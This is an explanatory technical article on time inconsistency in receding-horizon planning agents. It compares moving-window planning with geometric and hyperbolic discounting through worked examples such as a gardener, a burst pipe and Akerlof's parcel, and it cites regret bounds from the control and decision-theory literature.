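# Time inconsistency in agents that re-plan over a moving window

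## What is an agent that plans over a moving window?

An agent that plans over a moving window works out the best course of action for a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state, with the window moved one step forward. A chess program that searches six moves deep before every move works roughly like this. So does a refinery controller that computes valve settings for the next hour, applies the first, and recomputes a minute later. Engineers call this method receding-horizon control or model predictive control, and an agent that follows it is a receding-horizon agent.

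An agent that plans over a moving window counts what happens inside the window and gives everything later a weight of zero. The window moves forward in time with the agent, so the agent never reaches its edge. As a result, the agent may allow harm that falls beyond the window, or even postpone harm until then. It may also keep dropping its plans as new days enter the window.

Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces planning over a moving window to a 1963 paper by Propoi and adds that others reinvented it several times that decade, with little effect because computers were too slow. It took hold in the 1970s in chemical plants, which change slowly enough for the computers of the time to control, and theory followed in the 1980s. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, date the first application at Shell Oil to 1973. Richalet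 and colleagues published the first account of industrial uses in 1976, after trying the method on a refinery column, a power-plant steam generator and a PVC plant. The Shell program benefited from a strike, which the engineer Charles Cutler recalls in an email reprinted in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025). The strike kept him inside the New Orleans refinery for three or four months, with the authority to test an idea he had sketched in a 1969 thesis proposal.

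Since then the method has spread to cars, drones and walking robots. Game programs with a fixed search depth use a similar method, as do some agents built on language models, which make a plan, take one action, read the result and plan again.

### The loop

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, breaks one cycle into four steps, which in plain words are these:

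1. Observe. Estimate the present state of the world from the latest measurements.
2. Optimise. Use a model of the world to find the sequence of H actions that scores best from that state, where H is the length of the window.
3. Act once. Carry out the first action and no other.
4. Move the window one step on and go back to the beginning.

Lee writes that the other H − 1 actions in the sequence "are not commitments to future actions". The agent plans them so that it can choose a sensible first action. The method's strength comes from discarding them and planning again. If a gust of wind knocks a drone sideways, the next plan starts from where the drone is rather than where the agent had expected it to be.

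The planner does not usually account for any of this while it plans. *SACBP* (2020), a paper on robots that must act on uncertain information, describes the usual method as optimising a fixed sequence of actions, with feedback only from re-planning. So each time it plans, the agent computes as if it will follow the whole plan. Economists call an agent naive if it expects to do so, and sophisticated if it foresees its later changes of preference and plans around them.

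Lee says the window should be long enough to cover the important consequences of the first action. For example, suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 0.25 metres and half a second to stop. If its controller plans only 0.2 seconds ahead, the cart covers 0.2 metres within the window, so the wall doesn't affect the plan until it is 0.2 metres away. By then the cart can't stop in time, even if the controller re-plans a hundred times a second.

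### What the agent adds up

At each time t the agent chooses the plan with the highest score, and the score is a sum over the window:

J(t) = Σ γ^k × [ r(t+k) − h(t+k) ], for k = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here r is the reward at a step, h is the harm, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an outcome once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a harm of 10 counts as 10 today, 9 tomorrow and 8.1 the day after.

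There are several reasons to discount. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention that γ can stand for a fixed interest rate or for the chance of surviving each step. An agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at every step, and cares about nothing after its death, discounts the future by a factor of γ per step. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for an agent that might go on forever.

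With γ = 0.9 and H = 3, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Under discounting alone, the weights would keep shrinking but never reach zero. The window alone causes the drop from 0.81 to 0, and most of the trouble comes from that drop.

Control engineers tend to write the same objective as a cost to minimise. The standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2020), sums a cost over the steps of the window without discounting (γ = 1) and adds a terminal value, which depends on the state in which the plan ends and represents everything after the window. The formula above omits this term, so it gives everything after the window a value of zero.

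### Planned path and actual path

Suppose a gardener has one row of potatoes to dig up. The crop is worth 5 on Monday and gains 2 a day. Backache from digging takes 2 off that value on any day, so the net gain is 3 on Monday, 5 on Tuesday, 7 on Wednesday, 9 on Thursday and 11 on Friday. The gardener knows all these figures from the start. Each of the gardener's plans covers three days and discounts with γ = 0.9.

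| Planning on | Dig today | Dig tomorrow | Dig the day after | Best plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.81 × 7 = 5.67 | dig on Wednesday | gardener waits |
| Tuesday | 5 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 | dig on Thursday | gardener waits |
| Wednesday | 7 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.81 × 11 = 8.91 | dig on Friday | gardener waits |

On Monday the gardener planned to wait, wait and dig, but then waited all three times. Control theorists call the planned path open loop and the actual path closed loop.

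The potatoes grew exactly as expected between Monday and Wednesday, but the weight of Thursday rose from zero on Monday to 0.81 on Tuesday. A plan reversal is a departure from an earlier plan that comes from a change in how outcomes are weighted, and not from new information.

Changing the plan repeatedly need not do any damage. If the crop keeps gaining 2 a day, the gardener changes the date every day until Sunday, then settles on the Tuesday of the second week and digs then. On the first Monday, a gardener with the same discount factor and no window would already have picked that Tuesday. The six abandoned plans make little difference to the crop, but they matter more to anyone who relied on one of them, such as a neighbour expecting potatoes for dinner on Wednesday.

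The same gap appears in engineering, even when the model is perfect. Lee attributes the difference between one plan and the next to new information about the state, the target or the constraints, and in practice that is usually right. But Grüne, in *Economic receding horizon control without terminal constraints*, gives a small example with no new information. A quantity doubles at every step unless the controller pushes against it. Pushing takes effort, and the quantity must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The policy that takes the least effort in the long run is to bring the quantity to zero and leave it there. Starting from 0.5 with a window of five steps, the first plan instead takes the quantity down to about 0.18 and then lets it climb back to 0.5 by the last step, because the effort of holding it there would fall outside the window. Every later plan also ends at the upper limit. Yet the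 quantity never goes back up, because the controller carries out only the first push of each plan, and it settles at about 0.05. The actual path is far better than any of the plans, so the plans are a poor guide to how this controller behaves.

### Time consistency

An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers what it planned when it reaches a situation it planned for, provided it has learned nothing unexpected. Lattimore and Hutter define this formally by treating a plan as a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and by letting the agent have a different set of weights at each time. The agent is time-consistent if, for every history in every environment, its weights on reaching that history lead to the same action as its weights at any earlier time.

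Under that definition, a plan is a rule and not a list of dates, so a gardener who meant to dig on Wednesday unless it rained, and who stays indoors because it is raining, has kept to the plan. The definition also covers every environment, so an agent can fail it without ever reversing a plan in its own environment. For example, if the potatoes had stopped growing on Monday, the gardener would have dug them up that day, with or without a moving window. A theorem establishes which ways of weighting the future satisfy the definition. The moving window does not, and neither does hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones.

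### A window that moves and an end date that stays

Now suppose the gardener is moving house on Wednesday night and has no use for potatoes left in the ground. The gardener counts three days on Monday, two on Tuesday, and one on Wednesday. Monday's plan is still to dig on Wednesday. On Tuesday the choice is between 5 today and 6.3 tomorrow, so the gardener keeps to the plan and digs on Wednesday.

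The arithmetic and the length of Monday's plan are the same as before, but no new day ever enters the comparison. Lee calls this a shrinking horizon, as opposed to a receding one, and warns that it is a different control problem. Lattimore and Hutter call the two cases "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon", and show that only the first is time-consistent. Planning with a fixed lifetime requires knowing the end date in advance. A refinery has no closing day to plan towards, so its controller uses a moving window.

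A window can serve two purposes. It can express what the agent cares about, as in Lattimore and Hutter's definition of the constant horizon, where the agent has no interest in anything H or more steps away. It can also save computation, which is its usual purpose in engineering. Rawlings and colleagues say that the controller with the best behaviour would solve the problem over an unlimited future, but that present computing methods generally can't do this, so the window is used to get an answer in time to be useful.

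The two kinds of agent can behave identically, step for step, so watching them will not always tell you which you have. If the window is a shortcut to a longer-run aim, the agent can be wrong by the standard of that aim. It then makes sense to ask, as Grüne does, how far the actual path falls short of the best one over an unlimited future. In the doubling example, the shortfall shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer, so a faster computer helps by making longer windows practical. If the window is the preference itself, the agent has no longer-run aim, and more computing power only makes it better at pursuing the three days it cares about. Harm on the fourth day is not a mistake by the agent's own standard, though it may be a disaster for everyone else.

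### Four things to keep apart

People who worry about short-sighted planners often have one of four different things in mind.

- Unseen harm is harm that falls beyond the window at the moment when the agent chooses the action that causes it.
- Deferral is choosing an action because it moves a harm from inside the window to outside it.
- Plan reversal is dropping an earlier plan because the weights have changed, with no new information to justify it.
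- Harm limits that start afresh are limits that measure each step's harm against a new baseline (the state of affairs used for comparison), so that many small permitted harms can add up to a large one.

Each of these can occur without the others. The cart that hits the wall is a case of unseen harm, but it has not postponed anything or reversed a plan. The gardener reverses a plan six times and harms only the neighbour. Someone who takes out a loan for a repair because the first instalment falls due just after the window closes is deferring payment, but may follow that plan exactly. A factory with a daily cap on what it tips into a lake can keep to the cap every day, without ever changing its plan, and still eventually kill the fish.

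## When does a moving window make an agent reverse its own plans?

The gardener dropped six digging dates in a row without learning anything new about potatoes. Economists have studied this kind of behaviour in people since the 1950s. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a known period. The consumer is certain about everything, including future tastes, and picks the best plan today but can reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that the consumer generally won't stick to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected.

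### Distances and dates

Strotz separated two reasons for giving a future day more or less weight. He might value a glass of champagne next 26 September because that day is his birthday, or because it is a certain time away. Only the weight that depends on distance in time changes as the day approaches.

He proved that weights based on distance give consistent plans only if they shrink by the same factor with each step of delay, as γ^k does for a delay of k steps. In his illustration, someone decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. If each year of delay multiplies a weight by 0.9, then 1958 counts for 0.9 times as much as 1957, both in 1956 and in 1957, so the decision is the same in either year. Under any other pattern of weights, the ratio between the weights of some pair of dates changes as the dates get closer.

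Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose way of discounting can itself change with age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to date t. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t), for every date t from k onwards.

The later weights must be a rescaling of the first ones. Strotz's result follows. If weights depend only on distance, each date gets one step closer when the agent moves forward one step, and all the weights must rise by the same factor. Only the geometric sequence 1, γ, γ² and so on has this property.

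The wider theorem also allows weights that aren't geometric. An agent can give each date any weight, provided it never changes those weights. For example, an agent with a fixed lifetime can give a weight of 1 to every day up to the end and 0 to every day afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) give another example in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, a longer version of their paper, where date t has the weight t^(−β) with β above 1. An agent with these weights never reverses its plans, and it looks further ahead as it gets older.

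An agent can reverse its plans even when its weights are geometric at each step, if the discount factor changes between steps. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, describe an agent that can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 it discounts by 0.95 per step and prefers the 110 (89.6 against 85.7). At step 1 its discount factor has dropped to 0.75, and it prefers the 100 (56.3 against 46.4).

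### A choice between two dates

The proof of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem needs only a choice between two rewards. Suppose the agent can have a reward of r on an earlier date or a reward of 1 on a later date. It prefers the earlier reward if r is greater than the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's weight.

Suppose the rate is 0.5 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday, and r is 0.6. On Monday the agent plans to take the earlier reward, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. On Tuesday it switches to the later reward, because 0.6 is less than 0.7. Whenever the rate between two dates changes, a value of r halfway between the old and new rates produces a reversal. So if an agent never reverses a plan in any environment, its rates never change, which means all its weights rise or fall together.

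The other half of the proof is easier. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every plan's score by that number, so the best plan stays the best.

### What happens at the edge of the window

Take γ = 0.9 and H = 3 again, and compare the weights on two successive days.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Monday | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
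| Weight on Tuesday | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

Between Monday and Tuesday, the weights of Tuesday and Wednesday both rise by a factor of 1.11, as consistency requires. Thursday's weight should rise by the same factor, but it goes from zero to 0.81. The weights are therefore inconsistent, even though they are geometric inside the window. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the undiscounted window as a discount function, which they call "bounded planning". It is inconsistent for the same reason.

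The exchange rate between Wednesday and Thursday jumps from 0 on Monday to 0.9 on Tuesday. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 0.5 on Wednesday or 1 on Thursday. On Monday it plans to take Wednesday's reward, which scores 0.41, while Thursday's scores 0 because it is outside the window. On Tuesday the scores are 0.45 and 0.81, so the agent switches to Thursday's reward. The same reversal happens if Wednesday's reward is any other amount between 0 and 0.9.

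The rate between two dates changes only once, on the day the later date enters the window. So an agent reverses its plan only if something just past the edge of the window is worth more, after discounting, than what it has planned, and only if it is still free to switch when that thing enters the window. An agent in a steady routine may never reverse a plan. When the choice is between rewards, the agent always switches to the later one, whereas a hyperbolic discounter drifts towards the earlier one.

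With harms, the agent switches in the opposite direction, from the later option to the earlier one. Suppose it must suffer a harm of 0.5 on Wednesday or a harm of 1 on Thursday. On Monday it plans to take the larger harm, because Thursday is outside its window. On Tuesday both days are inside the window, so it chooses the smaller harm on Wednesday. The switch halves the harm, so the agent would have done worse by committing to its Monday plan.

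In simulations, such changes of plan often left the next action unchanged. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested agents that knew their environment exactly and searched ten steps ahead. At every step, an agent could take a reward of 4, which sent it back to the start of a path, or move along the path, which paid 1,000 on the sixth move. With γ at 0.6 or above, the agents always kept to the path and collected 33,000 in 200 steps, the most possible. But while some of their ten-step plans followed the path for all ten moves, others switched to the small rewards after five, because the second payment of 1,000 lay beyond the search.

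The researchers found no inconsistent actions by any geometric discounter, but they counted an action as inconsistent only if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. They chose this measure because the cut-off often makes the far end of a plan unrepresentative. The measure therefore misses most of the revisions that a moving window causes, and the result shows only that the agents did not change their plans for an action in the last step before taking it. One of the hyperbolic discounters, by contrast, took the reward of 4 at every step while planning to set out along the path at the next step, and it never set out.

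### Waiting forever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the revisions never stop. An agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, after which it gets nothing more. The reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, approaching 1. It gets no reward for waiting. The agent has a window of two steps and doesn't discount future rewards.

At the first step, the agent can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits and plans to stop then. At the second step, it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, so it never stops. Its total reward is zero, the worst possible, although it could have taken 1/2 at the first step. An agent that foresaw its own delays would stop at the first or second step.

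A longer window doesn't prevent the reversal. An agent with H = 100 plans at the first step to stop at step 100 and collect 100/101, but at the second step it prefers to stop at step 101.

An agent with a fixed lifetime does not reverse its plan. If only the first four steps count, it plans from the start to stop at the fourth, then does so and receives a reward of 4/5. A geometric discounter with no window also stops. With γ = 0.9, stopping at once is worth 0.5, waiting once 0.6, waiting twice 0.6075 and waiting three times 0.583, so it plans to wait twice. After the first wait, stopping is worth 0.667 now, 0.675 after one more wait and 0.648 after two, so it waits once more, as planned, and takes 3/4.

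The window only partly explains the endless delay. If the two-step agent also has a discount factor of 0.9, it compares 0.5 with 0.6 and waits, compares 0.667 with 0.675 and waits, then compares 0.75 with 0.72 and stops. The discounter with no window stops at the same step. An agent with γ below 1 can't postpone a single reward forever if the reward has a ceiling. To justify each delay, the reward has to grow by more than a factor of 1/γ for every step of waiting, and a reward with a ceiling can't keep growing that fast.

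An agent with no window and no discounting also has a problem here. It has no best plan, because waiting one more step always increases the reward. Lattimore and Hutter exclude this case by assumption. The endless delay therefore requires both a reward that keeps growing and an agent that does not discount delayed rewards.

Such rewards may be uncommon in practice. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare among game programs with a fixed search depth, presumably because few strategic games reward players this way.

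### How much can reversals cost?

Lattimore and Hutter measure the cost as regret. They take the best plan at the first step and the path the agent actually follows, score both with the weights the agent had at the first step, and subtract. The answer depends on how fast the weights change. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights at steps j and k, added up over all dates from the later of the two steps onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

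regret ≤ D(1, n) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(n−1, n),

where n is the step from which the first set of weights is zero. (The full theorem also allows for weights that never quite reach zero.)

To apply this to a discounted window, first put all the weights on one scale. Multiplying the weights at step k by γ^k changes none of the agent's plans, and it gives date t the weight γ^t in every window that includes it. The window at step k covers the dates from k to k + H − 1. One step later, the only change among the dates still to come is that date k + H now has a weight, so D(k, k+1) = γ^(k+H). The first window ends at date H, so n is H + 1. Adding up the one-step changes gives

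γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … + γ^(2H).

The remaining term, D(1, H+1), compares the first window with the window at step H + 1. These windows share no dates, and the second gives dates H + 1 to 2H the same weights as the sum above. So the regret is at most twice that sum, which is less than 2γ^(H+1)/(1 − γ).

The first plan can be worth at most γ + γ² + … + γ^H. Each term in the bound's sum is γ^H times the corresponding term here, so the agent can lose at most a fraction 2γ^H of that maximum. For γ = 0.95 and H = 100, this is about 1.2%. For the same γ and H = 5, it is 155%, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100%.

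In the longer version of the paper, Lattimore and Hutter drop the term D(1, n), which halves the bound to γ^H of the largest total, or 0.6% for the window of 100 steps and 77% for the window of five. A short argument confirms that half is enough in this case. It uses the sum of the rewards the agent has collected and the rewards it still plans to collect, with weights fixed by date. Re-planning never lowers this sum, because the old plan is still available and the new date adds a reward of zero or more. So after H steps the sum is at least the first plan's total. If the agent has collected less than that, the rewards it still plans to collect after date H must make up the difference, and those have little weight when γ^H is small.

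So an agent like this gives up a reward only when it expects at least as much later. With discounting, later rewards are worth less, so the agent has to collect most of its reward early. Without discounting, γ^H is 1 for any window length, and even the sharper bound allows the agent to lose everything. It can give up all the reward in its first plan for an equal reward later, then give that up for another. In the endless-delay example, the two-step agent initially plans for a reward of 2/3 but receives nothing.

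An agent with a large regret bound may still lose little or nothing. If the agent with γ = 0.95 and H = 5 faces the same growing reward, it plans at the first step to wait three times and take 4/5, and it does so. Its regret is zero, although the bound allows 77%. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret comes close to the limit in their general theorem, but their agent, unlike one with a discounted window, gives the present step no weight and so always prefers to start tomorrow.

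### Judging by the longer run

Regret in this sense is measured against the first window. If the window is only a shortcut, it is better to compare the agent with one that has the same discount factor and no window. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) shows that, if rewards are never negative, the moving window loses at most γ^H of the largest possible total over an unlimited future. The proof also shows that the agent receives at least the total reward of its first plan, again because each new plan adds to the old one or leaves it unchanged.

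If rewards can be negative, the limit doubles to 2γ^H. The agent may then get less than it expected from its first plan, because negative rewards outside the first window can later reduce the total.

The window these bounds require grows quickly as γ approaches 1. For rewards that are never negative, the table gives the shortest window that keeps the possible loss under 1% of the largest total.

| Discount factor γ | Steps needed |
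|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |

With harms included, the second row becomes 104 steps. These worst-case figures use nothing about the problem except the size of the largest reward or harm in a single step, so a particular agent may need far fewer steps. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) cites a related bound in which the error is also proportional to the mistake in the terminal value, the number that stands for everything after the window, so a good estimate of that value can make up for a short window.

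An agent with γ below 1 and a long window is therefore nearly consistent. It still fails the formal test, and someone could design a choice that makes it reverse its plan. But that choice matters little by the agent's own weights, because everything past the edge of the window has almost no weight anyway.

### A window of one step

With H = 1 the agent plans a single action and carries it out, so it has no plan left to reverse. It is still inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition, because its preferences change. On Monday the agent gives Tuesday no weight, so it doesn't care whether it gets a reward of 0 or 1 on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, it prefers 1.

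Whether to call the one-step agent inconsistent is a matter of taste, and the literature gives no clear answer. When Skalse and Abate restate Strotz's theorem, they list γ = 0 among the consistent cases, and a discount factor of 0 gives the same weights as a one-step window, with 1 for now and 0 for everything else. Yet their definition requires every strict preference to survive when both rewards move further away. The one-step agent prefers 1 today to 0 today but is indifferent between the same rewards tomorrow, so their definition, read strictly, excludes it. The agent can do a lot of harm by ignoring tomorrow, but it doesn't see any of that harm when it chooses.

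### Changing a plan because of news

Changing course because of new information doesn't make an agent time-inconsistent. Strotz assumed that the consumer's expectations all come true, so only the shifting weights can change the plan. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, also treat a plan as a rule that covers every possible observation, so news alone can't make an agent inconsistent. They give their agents a fixed lifetime because a moving window would make them inconsistent.

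The two causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a power grid operator plans ten days ahead because the weather forecast covers ten days. Each morning the forecast adds a day, and even a perfectly consistent planner would revise the schedule in response. New information doesn't explain the gardener's revision, because the gardener already knew on Monday what the potatoes would be worth on Thursday. The grid operator may revise for both reasons. Nobody can forecast the wind on day eleven, but people will certainly need electricity that day. If the operator's plan gives that need no weight until it enters the window, part of tomorrow's revision will come from the window moving rather than from the new forecast.

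## How does this differ from hyperbolic discounting?

Someone who books a dentist's appointment three weeks ahead and cancels on the morning itself has known about the date all along. No day has newly come into view. Economists usually explain broken plans of this kind by hyperbolic discounting, in which something d days away has a weight of

1 / (1 + κd),

where κ (kappa) is a positive number that sets how steep the discounting is. With κ = 1 the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25, 0.2 and so on. One day's delay halves the value of something available now, but takes only a fifth off the value of something three days away. Under geometric discounting, a day's delay takes off the same fraction at any distance.

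Many economists use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. Here γ is the ordinary discount factor, which they write as δ, so the usual name is the β-δ model. The factor β lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of everything except the present, which creates an extra preference for the present called present bias. When β is 1 there is no bias and the discounting is geometric, and when β is 0 the agent has a window of one step.

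A hyperbolic discounter gives some weight to every future harm, whereas a windowed agent ignores any harm beyond its window. With κ = 1, a hyperbolic discounter gives a harm 1,000 days away a weight of about 0.001, and this weight rises gradually as the harm gets closer. For a windowed agent, the weight jumps from zero when the harm enters the window.

### The same choice, opposite reversals

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 6 on Thursday or 10 on Friday. The table compares a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 and a windowed agent with H = 4 and γ = 0.9.

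| Deciding on | Hyperbolic: 6 on Thursday | Hyperbolic: 10 on Friday | Windowed: 6 on Thursday | Windowed: 10 on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.5 | 2 | 4.37 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 2.5 | 4.86 | 7.29 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 3.33 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Thursday | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

From Monday to Wednesday, the hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 10, but on Thursday it takes the 6. The windowed agent plans on Monday to take the 6, but it changes its plan on Tuesday and gets the 10. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and γ = 1 also takes the 6 on Thursday, because it discounts the 10 to 5.

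The reason is again the rate between the two dates, which is Friday's weight divided by Thursday's. The agent waits for the 10 if this rate is above 0.6. For the hyperbolic discounter, the rate falls as the dates approach, from 0.8 on Monday to 0.75, 0.67 and finally 0.5. For the quasi-hyperbolic agent, it stays at 1 until Thursday and then drops to 0.5. Present bias therefore makes both agents give up the 10 when Thursday arrives. For the windowed agent, the rate jumps up when Friday enters the window, so the agent prefers the earlier reward only until then.

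### Paying now to avoid a harm

The difference matters more when the agent has to pay for prevention. Suppose a hard frost on Friday will burst a pipe, which would cost the householder 5, unless they wrap it by Thursday, which costs 3.

On Monday, a hyperbolic householder with κ = 1 already has the frost in view. Wrapping the pipe that day would cost 3, wrapping it on Thursday feels like 0.75, and the burst feels like 1. The householder plans to wrap it on Thursday and keeps that plan on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday, wrapping the pipe costs 3 and the burst feels like 2.5, so the householder leaves the pipe alone and it bursts.

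On Monday, a householder with a four-day window doesn't count the frost and plans to do nothing. On Tuesday the frost enters the window. After weighting, the burst counts as 3.65 and wrapping the pipe on Thursday counts as 2.43, so the householder plans to wrap it on Thursday, and does.

Suppose the only shop that sells pipe wrapping closes for the week on Monday evening. The windowed householder does nothing on Monday, then wants to pay on Tuesday but can't, which is a case of unseen harm. The hyperbolic householder doesn't pay on Monday either, because paying 3 today seems worse than a burst pipe that feels like a loss of 1. But two weeks earlier, they would have planned to go to the shop that Monday, so this failure is a plan reversal. Telling them about the frost again wouldn't help, because they already knew about it.

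Neither case is deferral in the sense of moving a harm outside the window. The frost comes on Friday whatever anyone does.

### Akerlof's parcel

The economist George Akerlof described his own version of this in 1991. Every morning he resolved to send a parcel the next day, and months passed before a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2018) turned the story into a general model of a person working through a task.

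In their model, a task is a network in which each point is a state of progress and each link is an action with a cost. The agent has to get from the start to the goal. At every point it works out the lowest-cost route to the goal, counting the next link in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It takes one link and then works out the route again. It therefore re-plans as a receding-horizon agent does, but it weights costs differently and always plans all the way to the goal.

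One of their examples has three routes. The first has links that cost 16, 2 and 2, for a total of 20. The other two share a first link that costs 8. The second route's remaining links cost 8 and 8, for a total of 24, and the third's cost 2 and 16, for a total of 26. With β = 1/2, the agent initially estimates the routes' costs as 18, 16 and 17, so it sets out on the second. After the first link it compares 8 + 4 = 12 with 2 + 8 = 10 and switches to the third. Its total cost is 26, compared with 20 on the first route.

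An agent with a two-step window and no discounting makes the opposite switch on the same network. At the start it sees only the first two costs of each route, which add up to 18, 16 and 10, so it sets out on the third. One step later it can also see the last link. The remaining cost is now 16 by the second route and 18 by the third, so it switches to the second, for a total cost of 24.

In the parcel version of the network, each day of delay costs 1 and sending the parcel costs c. Sending it today costs c, while sending it tomorrow feels like 1 + βc. The agent therefore waits whenever

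c > 1 / (1 − β).

Kleinberg and Oren write this as (b − 1)c > b, with b = 1/β. In their retelling of Akerlof's original story, where the bias applies to the effort of sending but not to the daily cost, the condition is (b − 1)c > 1. Neither condition depends on the date, so an agent that waits on the first day waits every day until the deadline. With β = 1/2, c = 2.5 and 30 days to send the parcel, its total cost is 29 for the days of delay plus 2.5 for sending, or 31.5.

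A windowed agent with no discounting would never plan to send the parcel tomorrow, since waiting a day adds 1 to the total. It sends the parcel at once if c is less than H, the number of days of delay in its window, and otherwise doesn't plan to send it at all.

The two kinds of agent also differ in whether they finish what they start. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student takes a three-week course with two small projects. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4 and a week with both takes 9, while finishing the course is worth 16 units. With β = 1/2, the student initially plans to do one project in the second week and one in the third. In the second week, the student prefers to leave both for the third. In the third week, doing both takes 9 units of effort but the reward feels like 8, so the student drops out. A student with no discounting would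 have left on the first day with a two-week window, because the reward was out of view, but would have finished with a three-week window.

### How much procrastination can cost

Delay does much more harm when the task grows in the meantime. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the effort needed to finish is multiplied by 1.9 every day. An agent with β = 1/2 gives future effort half weight, so finishing tomorrow always looks slightly easier than finishing today (half of 1.9 is 0.95). The agent therefore keeps waiting, and after ten days the task takes about 613 times the original effort.

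This is close to the worst possible case. If the lowest cost of finishing from the present state is x, the agent moves to another state only when the cost of the move plus β times the lowest remaining cost from there is no more than x. The lowest remaining cost therefore can't rise by more than a factor of b in one step. In a network with n points, the agent's total cost is at most b^(n−2) times the lowest possible cost. Kleinberg and Oren also proved that, in large networks, losses can grow exponentially only if the task contains something like the parcel problem, with a long series of points at each of which the agent can either finish or keep putting it off.

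A longer window reduces the worst-case loss of a discounted windowed agent. Lengthening the window would not help a present-biased agent, which already looks ahead to the end of the task.

The arithmetic of the parcel example also applies to a fishery. Suppose its manager can rest it for a year, giving up 4 tonnes of fish that year for an extra 6 tonnes the year after. With β = 1/2 and no other discounting, resting it now gives up 4 tonnes for a gain that feels like 3, while resting it next year gives up what feels like 2 tonnes for the same gain. The manager therefore always plans to rest the fishery next year, but keeps fishing. Hepburn, Duncan and Papachristodoulou have modelled a hyperbolic planner who runs down a fishery. A windowed manager would rest it as soon as the extra fish fell inside the window. But if the stock took five years to recover and the window covered only three, the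 manager would never plan to rest it.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

All the present-biased agents so far have been naive. They expect to follow today's plan, even if they dropped the same plan yesterday.

A sophisticated agent works backwards from the deadline. In the 30-day parcel example, with β = 1/2 and c = 2.5, the agent has to send the parcel on day 30. On day 29 it would wait, because waiting a day and then sending feels like 2.25, while sending immediately feels like 2.5. On day 28 it would send, because it knows that waiting would mean sending on day 30, which feels like 2.75. The pattern repeats back to day 1, so the agent would send on even days and wait on odd ones. It therefore waits on day 1 and sends the parcel on day 2, for a total cost of 3.5 instead of 31.5.

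Foresight doesn't always help this much. The sophisticated householder with the freezing pipe knows on Monday that Thursday's plan will fail. But on Monday the effort of wrapping the pipe still counts as 3, while the burst feels like only 1, so the householder does nothing. The naive householder also does nothing, but intends to wrap the pipe later. The sophisticated one might pay a plumber in advance or otherwise restrict their own choices on Thursday, which the naive one sees no reason to do.

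Foresight works differently for a windowed agent. If the agent truly doesn't care about anything beyond four days, knowing on Monday that on Tuesday it will start to care about Friday's frost gives it no reason to act on Monday. If the window is only there to save computation, the same knowledge shows that the window is too short.

### A simulated procrastinator

Lamont and colleagues simulated hyperbolic discounters with κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2, using the same ten-step search. Only the agent with a κ of 1.8 procrastinated. At every step it planned to take the small reward of 4 once, follow the path for six moves and then go back to the small rewards, but it never set out along the path. It collected 792 in total, out of a possible 33,000. At the other settings, the agents planned either to take the small reward throughout or to follow the path throughout, and did as they had planned.

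This result illustrates endless procrastination well, but it is poor evidence about hyperbolic discounting. Under the paper's printed discounting formula, setting out at once with κ = 1.8 is worth about 101 over the ten steps, and waiting one step is worth about 90. Setting out at once is also worth more at every other value of κ tested. Yet the agents with κ below 1.8 never set out and those with κ above 1.8 did, although a higher κ should make an agent less patient. The result probably owes more to the approximate search or the coding of the weights than to the formula.

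### What people do

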